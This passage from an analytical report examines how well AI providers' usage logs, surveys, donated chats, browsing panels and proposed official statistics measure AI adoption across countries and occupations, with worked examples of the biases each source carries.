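Part of the conflict arises because OpenAI measures each group's growth relative to its own level in July 2023. Suppose use rises from 1% to 10% of people in a poor country and from 10% to 40% in a rich one. Use has grown tenfold in the poor country and fourfold in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 9 percentage points to 30. Similarly, OpenAI reports that Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd in messages per person in early 2026, but Haiti could have done so while falling further behind the leaders.

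This can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's figures show no catching up in relative terms either. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Claude's use has become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-person use rising from 45% to 48% in February data (Anthropic, 2026). ChatGPT may be spreading quickly in poorer countries while AI use as a whole is not, especially if people there are switching to ChatGPT from other products. The starting dates also differ, and much of ChatGPT's relative growth could have come before 2025.

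### A three-factor example

Three things determine how much AI use a provider records in a country:

recorded use = share of people online × use among those online × share of that use the provider sees

Suppose that 40% of people in a poorer country are online, 30% of those use AI, and the provider's logs include half of those users. The logs then cover 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 6% of the population. In a richer country where 95% of people are online, 30% of those use AI, and the logs include 90% of those users, the logs cover 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26% of the population. The two figures differ even though people online are equally likely to use AI in both countries.

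True use in the example is 12% in the poorer country and 28.5% in the richer one, so the real ratio is 2.4, but the recorded ratio is 4.3. Adjusting only for internet access doesn't correct this error. Dividing recorded use by the share of people online gives 15% and 27%, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that people online in the poorer country are much less interested in AI.

The third factor can also create false trends. If a cheaper subscription drew people away from rival products and raised the provider's share of the poorer country's AI use from 50% to 75%, recorded use would rise from 6% to 9% without anyone new starting to use AI.

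Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much internet access contributes to the gap in AI use. About 90% of people in the Global North and 66% in the South have internet access. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by these shares gives 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South, so internet access accounts for roughly half of the proportional gap. The rest could reflect lower interest, weaker digital skills, or use missing from Microsoft's data.

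In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access for which Misra and colleagues had separate estimates, an average of 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% elsewhere. Among people online, however, the rate was 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the main barrier is access rather than lack of demand.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the people who get online first in a poor country tend to be richer, younger and better educated than those who don't. If the poorer country in the example doubled internet access to 80%, but the newcomers used AI at half the rate of the people already online, total use would reach 18%, not 24%. Misra and colleagues accept that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists skills, management and institutions among the obstacles,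 which a better connection would not remove.

### How Microsoft fills the gaps

Microsoft's estimates of AI use in poor countries depend heavily on its adjustments. The data come mainly from desktop computers, but many people in these countries use only a phone. Misra and colleagues therefore scale up desktop use by each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If 4% of people used AI on a computer and mobile traffic were three times desktop traffic, the method would put mobile use at 12%. After subtracting a small overlap for people who use both, the total would be 15.5%, with only about a quarter based on observed computer use. The method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportions as their other web use, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to check.

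Other adjustments push the estimates towards an average. If a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's, the researchers use the regional ratio, which lowers the estimates for the countries that depend most on phones. If few people in a country agree to send Microsoft their data, the researchers blend the country's figure with the world average. A country with half the usual agreement rate gets a figure halfway between the two, which would raise the estimate for a country with little AI use. The researchers also set a minimum for computer ownership so that the poorest countries don't get implausibly low estimates.

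Countries with too little traffic or fewer than 2 million people share a regional estimate. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, shares an estimate of 8.71% with Ghana, Mali, Niger and Liberia. Burundi and Ethiopia are both at 6.37%. When Misra and colleagues divide these shared estimates by each country's internet access, Burundi comes out with 55% of people online using AI, ahead of Norway's 46%. Burundi's figure is high because its regional estimate is divided by very low national internet access, so it is not evidence of unusual enthusiasm there. The comparison of 15 countries above avoids this problem because it uses only countries with estimates of their own.

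### What goes missing

A provider's country figures leave out use in countries it doesn't serve, such as China in the Claude data. People can get round such limits with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Anthropic locates conversations by internet address and drops those it recognises as coming from VPNs. Any it doesn't recognise would count towards the country where the VPN's server is, which could noticeably raise the score of a small country that hosts many servers.

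In Microsoft's data, the share of working-age people in China who use AI rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. Microsoft could detect this rise because DeepSeek is one of the 19 products it tracks. But it doesn't track other popular Chinese chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi, and it warns that its data for China, Russia and Iran are incomplete. The OECD counts users of only three chatbots, all American, because it assumes that people who use others nearly always use one of these too. That may be true in the countries it covers, but it is a poor assumption for China. Providers also have no usage records for models that people download and run on their own computers.

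The measures can also undercount people who use AI on phones. The OECD's measure excludes chatbot apps, so it misses anyone who only uses the ChatGPT app. Someone who uses an assistant inside WhatsApp may not appear in any of the four measures. When a family shares one phone and one account, all their messages count, but they appear as one user. Measures of users will therefore understate AI use where sharing is common, while measures of messages per person are less affected.

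Privacy rules then remove much of the remaining data. Anthropic publishes data on a task in a country only if at least 15 of that country's sampled conversations concern the task. A country with 300 conversations in the sample can therefore show at most 20 tasks. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports that 29.4% of conversations had no usable task label in the country data, compared with 2.7% in the global data. Most of the difference comes from this rule.

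Nearly a fifth of the million conversations in the February 2026 sample also lack a published country. Fan and Nguyen attribute 181,586 of these to countries with fewer than 200 conversations each. That can't be right, because even 250 such countries would account for fewer than 50,000. Until somebody explains where these conversations came from, each country's share of Claude use is less certain than the sample size suggests.

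Language affects both how much people use AI and how well researchers can describe that use. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, which Microsoft attributes partly to GPT-5 improving ChatGPT's Korean. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access predict. The evidence for Malawi is weak because Misra and colleagues give it the same regional estimate as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique.

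The AI models that label conversations may also make more mistakes in these languages. Anthropic tested its newer labels on a small set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback, which it says don't fully represent its traffic. One of those labels estimates the years of schooling needed to understand a user's message. A well-educated Tanzanian writing simple English as a third language could score low, and an analyst comparing countries might mistake the low score for less education.

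### American job descriptions and informal work

Fan and Nguyen used Claude's logs to estimate who benefits from AI in each country. They multiplied the number of conversations about each task by the hours Claude estimated it had saved, then checked whether those savings fell in high-paid or low-paid occupations. Their concentration index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when better-paid occupations get more than their share of the savings. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5% of workers. They conclude that nearly all the gains in developing economies go to a small professional group.

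The log data probably exaggerate this pattern. Their tasks come from O\*NET, which describes American occupations, many of them salaried jobs with fixed duties. In countries where most people work informally, without a contract or registration, one person may grow maize, sell phone credit and repair roofs in the same month. If a farmer with two acres asks Claude about leaf damage, the closest match in O\*NET could be a plant scientist's task, and the time saved would then count as a professional's gain. Similarly, a market trader who asks how to price stock could be counted as a marketing specialist.

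Hiding rare tasks pushes the index in the same direction. In a country with few conversations, the tasks that pass the threshold will usually be the most common ones, such as coding and coursework, which both belong to professional occupations. Of the 81 countries Fan and Nguyen could follow over three rounds of data, 20 had all their published conversations in a single occupational group. Fan and Nguyen's assumption that the hidden conversations have much the same mix of tasks as the visible ones is unlikely to hold, because the rule hides tasks for being rare in that country.

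Converting American occupation codes to international ones adds a smaller error. Technicians make up about 17% of employment, but the conversion assigns them no conversations because it puts their work under professionals. This makes AI's gains look more concentrated, which favours Fan and Nguyen's conclusion, although they call the bias conservative.

The finding is probably still partly true, because few Tanzanian farmers have a computer and people with office jobs use AI more in every country with good data. But the logs can't show whether the index for Tanzania should be 0.98 or, say, 0.7.

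Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time AI saves is worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. To extend their estimate from Claude to all AI products, they assume that Claude has a quarter of the market in every country, which weakens the comparison. If Claude's true share were 25% in rich countries and 10% in poor ones, the figure for poor countries would be too low by a factor of 2.5, even before accounting for any difference in how well the classifier works. Correcting an error of that size would narrow the gap between the two groups but not close it.

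### Why coursework looms large in poorer countries

Anthropic found that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude conversations in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, while personal use is most common in rich countries. Indonesia had the highest coursework share, compared with 19% worldwide. The comparison includes only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, so the very poorest countries are mostly missing.

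A larger share of coursework among chats in poorer countries does not by itself show that students there rely more on AI. Suppose that students in two countries behave identically and produce 10 coursework chats a month for every 100 adults. Other people produce another 10 chats in the poorer country and another 90 in the richer one. Coursework is then half of all chats in the poorer country and a tenth in the richer one.

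Anthropic offers a similar explanation, that the first people to use Claude in a poorer country tend to be programmers and students, and other uses follow as more people join. This fits the figures for India, where coding made up more than half of Claude use in 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. A country can have a high coursework share but little coursework use per person. One with a usage index of 0.2 and a coursework share of 40% would have about a quarter as many coursework chats per person as one with Denmark's index of 2.1 and a share of 15%.

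Early adopters may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic also suggests that free accounts suit homework better than demanding work such as software engineering, which would lower the share of work use where people can't afford a subscription. People in richer countries may also have more free time and steadier internet access for personal use. Microsoft found the same link between low income and school use in its own data, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude.

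Following the same countries over time would be a better test. If selection explains the pattern, the coursework share should fall as more people in a country start using Claude. Globally, the share of conversations about educational tasks instead rose from 9% in January 2025 to 15% in November. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because many of Claude's new users may have been students and the academic calendar affects both figures.

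### Surveys and estimates that don't use logs

Household survey interviewers can visit homes without internet access, but few poorer countries have included questions about AI in their surveys. Researchers have mostly used these surveys to estimate how many jobs AI could affect.

The broadest such estimate comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (2025), by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, estimates that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, with 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The employment figures come from national labour surveys, which include many informal workers. To rate exposure, the researchers started with Poland's official list of job tasks and a survey of 1,640 workers, then compared the workers'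 answers with those of international experts. Using Polish tasks avoids relying on O\*NET, but farm work in Poland also differs greatly from farm work in Malawi.

Exposure to AI is also a poor guide to its use where workers have no computer. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), a study for the ILO and the World Bank, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta combined household and labour surveys from across Latin America with estimates of how likely workers were to use digital technology in their jobs. Nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from AI lacked that technology. Urban, formally employed and better-educated workers were more exposed, and they are also the most likely to appear in an AI provider's logs.

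The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed people in 21 countries for its *Human Development Report 2025*. About a fifth of respondents said they already used AI. In countries with low or medium scores on the Human Development Index, about two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. Expectations are a poor guide to behaviour, and the 21 countries don't represent all the others, but the answers suggest considerable interest in AI in places where recorded use is low.

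### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

A few randomised trials have tested AI tools in poorer countries. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, followed 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months. About half, chosen at random, received access through WhatsApp to a business adviser built on GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide.

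Access to the AI adviser had no effect on average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did 8% to 10% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. In American customer support, by contrast, the least skilled workers gained most. Call-centre staff ask for help with similar problems every day, and the software was trained on thousands of earlier chats. A shop owner short of cash may need advice that a chatbot can't reliably give.

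The participants had phones and used WhatsApp, so the trial can't show what would happen to traders without either. Country figures that count messages from personal ChatGPT accounts or visits to chatbot websites also miss this kind of AI use, because messages to the adviser pass through WhatsApp and a developer's connection to OpenAI.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a test of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot to practise English for six weeks, with teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Their scores on a broader test that included digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by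 0.31 standard deviations. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with higher marks gained more than the rest.

The comparison pupils had no extra classes, so some of the gain may come from the six weeks of additional teaching rather than the chatbot. The programme also depended on schools with working computers and an internet connection. As with the trials at software companies, the tool may work unusually well in places that are able to host an experiment. Many Nigerian children never reach senior secondary school, and the results don't show what a chatbot could do for them.

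## Study designs that could correct the picture

Reweighting, the cheapest correction, uses data researchers already have. Other corrections need new data, such as job records matched to chat accounts, panels recruited without an AI company's help, or new questions in government surveys.

### Reweighting and adoption rates

Suppose half of a country's workers have office jobs and half have manual jobs, but 90% of the people in an AI company's logs are office workers and 10% are manual workers. Office workers who use AI save 2 hours a week, and manual workers who use it save 1. The average in the logs is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 hours. Reweighting the two groups to match the workforce gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 hours.

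The reweighted figure would be right for the whole workforce only if everyone used AI. If half of workers have office jobs and half have manual jobs, AI saves users 2 hours in office jobs and 1 hour in manual jobs, and non-users save nothing, then the true average depends on how many people in each group use it. With 60% of office workers and 10% of manual workers using AI, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.65 hours. Reweighting removes only about a third of the error.

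The reweighted figure of 1.5 hours also understates the average saving among AI users. In this example they make up 35% of workers and save an average of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86 hours, which is close to the raw log's average. Manual workers are a small share of the log mostly because few of them use AI, so weighting them up to half moves the estimate away from the users' average. The average saving would be 1.5 hours if everybody used AI and new users saved as much as existing users in the same kind of job, which is unlikely if the people with the most to gain start first.

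Weighting by occupation therefore can't replace adoption rates from a survey that counts non-users. The range that Yin and Ogut built from original and reweighted estimates has the same problem, since neither end uses a surveyed adoption rate. With those rates, the correction is easy. Even multiplying the raw 1.9 hours by the overall adoption rate of 35% gives 0.67 hours, very close to the true value.

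Reweighting costs almost nothing but makes estimates less precise. In a sample of 900 office workers and 100 manual workers, giving the two groups equal weight would count each manual worker nine times as much as each office worker, and the result would be about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted people. The lost precision hardly matters for a million conversations, but it does for a survey of a few thousand users. The analyst also has to know each user's occupation, which logs rarely record.

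The accuracy of the adoption rates depends on the survey behind them. The American Real-Time Population Survey is cheap, but it recruits online. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) instead uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, run by the EU agency Eurofound. Its interviewers questioned about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in 35 countries face to face, for 45 minutes on average. The sample includes self-employed people and workers who would never join an online panel. However, it averages only about 1,050 workers per country, too few for a reliable rate in most detailed occupations, and most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024. Its cost also makes it hard to repeat every quarter, as the American survey does.

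### Linking users and workers to other records

Researchers can fill in a user's missing occupation by matching accounts to outside data. For OpenAI's 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, a vendor gathered publicly available information on about 130,000 users of personal accounts, including their industry, broad occupation, seniority, employer size and highest degree. The matching took place in a data clean room, a secure system where two organisations can run agreed calculations on their combined records without seeing each other's.

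A committee of six of the paper's authors, and then the data partner, had to approve each query. The system returned only figures that covered at least 100 users. If 99 of the users had been anaesthetists, the researchers could have learned about them only as part of a larger group, such as medical professionals.

According to UNU, work accounted for 57% of the messages from people in computing and mathematical occupations, the highest share of any group. In management and business, 52% of work messages were for writing. But getting information was among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation, as was making decisions and solving problems. This supports the view that the text of a chat is a poor guide to its author's job.

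The matching adds information about people already in the logs, but it doesn't add non-users or users with no public trace of their job, who probably include many cleaners, drivers and shop assistants. The paper warns that the matched users may not represent all users, and there is some sign that they don't. Work made up 37% of messages even from matched users without a bachelor's degree, compared with about 33% of messages in OpenAI's main sample, although differences in how the two samples were drawn could explain part of the gap. To protect privacy, the vendor deleted the job data when the study ended, so nobody can check or extend the results with the same records.

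A study can instead start with workers and ask which of them use AI. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this with DiWaBe, a representative German survey linked to information about each worker and workplace. The 2024 survey covered about 9,800 employees who pay social insurance contributions. Exposure scores alone explained only 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations. In American data, Bick and colleagues found a range of 5% to 53%, depending on the score.

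Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that exposure predicts adoption badly because it measures only whether AI can do a task, not whether using it is worthwhile. A chatbot may be able to write a standard letter, but a clerk who writes one quickly for modest pay has little reason to use it if checking the result takes several minutes. Their index compares AI's productivity and the cost of using it with the worker's own productivity and pay. It explains almost 60% of the differences between occupations, and it differs substantially from the exposure-only model for about 30% of workers.

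The researchers used data on which workers had adopted AI to infer the cost of using it for each task, so some of the index's improved fit to adoption in the same data is expected. A better test would be whether the costs estimated from 2024 data predict who adopts AI later or in another country. Still, if exposure misclassifies around 30% of workers, many employment studies are comparing the wrong groups.

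The German design includes non-users and adds facts about their pay and employers that people often misreport. It misses most self-employed people and civil servants, who generally don't pay these contributions, and it doesn't record what anyone typed. It surveyed workers only once, so it can't show how adopters' pay changed afterwards, as the Danish register studies can. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that linking surveys to registers is necessary, because registers alone miss the reorganisation of work inside firms, while surveys alone can overstate AI's reach when reported time savings don't change pay or employment.

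The main drawback is the infrastructure required. Germany and Denmark already had records that researchers could link to a survey under strict rules, but a country without such records would need years to build them.

### Donated conversations

Outside researchers can also get conversations directly from users. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* uses chats from 2,626 Americans recruited by Measure Protocol, a company that pays people for data on their behaviour. Each participant chose to share a ChatGPT or Gemini history. The researchers received more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025, without names or other direct identifiers.

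In one study, researchers searched about 84,000 conversations on money and health for signs that an answer had confused someone, such as a repeated request or a question about what the answer meant. These signs were more common when people asked for research, comparisons or personalised analysis than when they asked for simple look-ups. Longer answers were not consistently harder to follow. The method can't detect people who gave up after one confusing answer, because they sent no further message.

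The volunteers don't seem to have been unusually heavy users. They sent about 3.4 prompts a day on average. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 3.7 each per day, although that figure is worldwide. The panel is less useful for comparing products, since 97% of the money and health conversations were with ChatGPT.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) relied on European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Participants requested their chat histories from OpenAI and uploaded them for up to $12 each. The researchers obtained 138,000 conversations going back to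 December 2022 for at most $3,600 in participant payments.

Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

Only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days could take part. This makes it possible to follow individuals over time, which other public data rarely allow. Of WildChat's 2.6 million users, 837 would have qualified. But the requirement also excludes occasional users and anyone who tried ChatGPT and stopped. If people who disliked its suggestions were more likely to stop, the rise in following suggestions would look steeper in this sample than among everyone who had ever used ChatGPT. The sample was also 61% male, whereas OpenAI found that in June 2025 slightly more than half of active users with names identifiable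 as masculine or feminine had typically feminine ones. Only four participants were 65 or older.

Participants wrote most of these messages before they had heard of the study, so they had little reason to change their behavior, as WildChat's users might have done. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for 142,808 conversations that people had published through sharing links. The team found the links through the Internet Archive. The argument is sound for how people behave during a chat, but these users chose which conversations to publish, which allows much more selection than handing over a whole history. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat may attract more abuse than ordinary products do, but people also seldom publish their worst conversations.

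Donated chat histories show what people do with a chatbot at home and at work, on free and paid accounts, without an AI company deciding what to release. They leave out non-users, and people willing to sell their private conversations for a few dollars may be less guarded, or poorer, than other users. Reweighting can adjust for income but not for how guarded people are about their privacy.

### Household browsing records

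Browsing panels include non-users, and they record what people do online before and after they start using AI. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) uses records from the home devices of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Comscore, an audience-measurement company, recruits the households, which install tracking software in return for incentives such as free programs.

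The sample over-represented households with incomes below $60,000 or above $200,000, and those headed by people aged 45 to 54. The researchers reweighted it to match the income and age of internet-using households in a Census Bureau survey. Reweighting adjusts for these differences, but not for whatever makes a family willing to install tracking software.

The researchers scored each household on how much of its browsing in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose content a chatbot could help with. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 1 percentage point (12%) more likely to have tried ChatGPT by December 2023. People mostly used it alongside sites for tasks such as education and job searches, and rarely during games or social media.

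To estimate ChatGPT's effect, Blank and colleagues used the earlier score to predict adoption. A simple comparison of households before and after adoption could mislead, because someone might start using ChatGPT when they begin a job search, and the job search itself would change their browsing. They found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent less time on productive sites and more on leisure sites, and concluded that it had made chores quicker. Some of those chores may instead have moved to a phone or a work computer, which the panel doesn't track.

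Such gaps seem to be large. If 1 percentage point is a 12% increase, only about 8% of households had tried ChatGPT on the tracked computer by the end of 2023. A Pew survey two months later found that 23% of adults had used it, and most households contain more than one person. The panel is good evidence of how browsing changes on a home computer, but it greatly understates how many people use AI. It also leaves out offline households. Researchers depend on a company for access, and the records include which sites people opened but not what they asked the chatbot.

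### Proposals for official statistics

Government agencies already hold records on far more workers and firms than any of these panels cover, but American records rarely combine data on jobs with data on AI use. Most of the 11 proposals in Goldschlag's June 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group would add a question or a link to an existing system.

Some proposals would have statistical agencies ask about AI more often. The Annual Business Survey reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 firms but includes AI questions only in some years, and its results for 2020 to 2022 came out in the autumn of 2024. Goldschlag wants the questions asked every year, along with more frequent AI supplements to the faster survey that runs every two weeks. The Current Population Survey has no questions on AI. Adding some about use at work and at home would include non-users and people without jobs. But the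 survey's sample is too small to study groups such as programmers in their early twenties, and every extra question takes up respondents' time.

Adding occupations to payroll-tax data would help with such small groups. American employers report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance systems, and the Census Bureau turns these reports into the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give hiring, departures and earnings by age, industry and place, but not by occupation. The Bureau could take occupations from income tax returns, on which people write their job. A Census working paper describes a large database of occupations built from these entries and job descriptions in the American Community Survey, but the Bureau would still have to match it to the payroll-tax records. States could instead require employers to report occupations, as Washington state has begun to do.

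If wage records included occupations, researchers could repeat the ADP study of young workers using nearly all employers, including the small firms and public bodies that are scarce among ADP's clients. The figures would arrive about nine months late. A national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days, could speed this up and would be especially useful if AI mainly reduces hiring. These records would still omit most self-employed people and wouldn't show who uses AI. The obstacles are mostly legal and administrative, since tax data are tightly protected, job titles on tax forms are messy, and 50 states would need to agree on a format.

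Another proposal is to link firms' survey answers on AI to their employees' records. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at other firms, instead of inferring AI use from exposure scores. Schroeder and Lodefalk (2026) have already made such a link for Denmark in *Who Adopts AI?*, combining two waves of representative firm surveys with employee registers. Firms with graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were more likely to adopt core AI technologies, while firms with graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI. A study that treats AI as one technology would miss this difference.

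In the United States, linking the two-weekly survey of firms to payroll records might also help with non-response, although Goldschlag doesn't make this argument. Most firms don't answer the survey, but payroll records cover them too. If the firms that answered had been growing faster or paying more beforehand, analysts could measure the difference and adjust for it. The link wouldn't show whether AI caused any difference in hiring, because adopters differ from other firms in many ways.

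Goldschlag also proposes that AI companies share data with statistical agencies. An agency could match an AI company's business customers to the agency's list of firms, much as the Census Bureau already does with patent holders. This would recover the company accounts and API traffic that most published logs leave out and let researchers reweight them properly, but it would miss employees who use personal or free accounts. AI companies could also agree on one method for classifying tasks. This would remove some of the differences between their figures, but would not alone identify users' jobs.

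Before the report appeared, the Census Bureau had already broadened its AI question for firms in November 2025 and run a second AI supplement that winter, nearly two years after the first. It had also asked workers about AI in its March 2026 household survey. Its Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to ask firms what they spent on AI in 2025, but the answers may take two years or more to appear, since only the 2023 results were available by mid-2026.

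The main benefit of a regular survey is that answers can be compared over time, but the two-weekly survey changed its wording in October, which has made this harder. In August, Anthropic described a pilot that opened its logs to outside researchers at universities and non-profits, but not to statistical agencies.

Goldschlag proposes using the monthly survey of job openings to ask employers how many people they hired or laid off because of AI. A bipartisan group of senators has called for similar counts. The answers could be informative for a few years, but Goldschlag expects them to become less reliable as AI becomes part of ordinary work and employers find it harder to separate its effects from those of their other changes.

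### Matching questions to designs

The best design depends on the claim. Even perfect records of users and non-users are not enough to measure how AI affects people who don't use it. For that, researchers would need to randomise the share of people with access in each place, as in the French job-placement study.

| Question | Design | Whom or what it recovers | What it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
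| What share of workers use AI? | Survey of a random sample, partly face to face | Non-users, including people offline | Hidden or unnoticed use; small occupations | Slow, expensive interviews |
| Which tasks do people in each job use it for? | Logs matched to job records | Users' occupations | Non-users; people with no public job record | Company co-operation and privacy controls |
| How does a person's use change over months? | Donated chat histories | Long histories that companies don't publish | Non-users, occasional users, very private people | Small payments, but small samples |
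| What else changes online when a household starts using AI? | Browsing panel | Non-users who are online | Phones, work computers, offline households | Access to commercial data |
| How much time does AI save the whole workforce? | Time savings from users, multiplied by surveyed adoption rates | Non-users, who count as zero | Effects on other people's time | Good data on both savings and adoption |
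| Do users' pay and jobs change? | Worker survey linked to registers over several years | Non-users, and people who change jobs | Harm or benefit that reaches both groups | National registers and legal access |
| Do firms that use AI hire fewer young people? | Firm survey linked to payroll-tax records with occupations | Small and public employers | Self-employed people; the reasons firms adopted AI | New reporting rules and data agreements |
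| Does AI help or harm people who don't use it? | Random variation in access between places as well as people | Non-users in places with and without AI | Effects that spread across the whole economy | Many places, some of which must go without |
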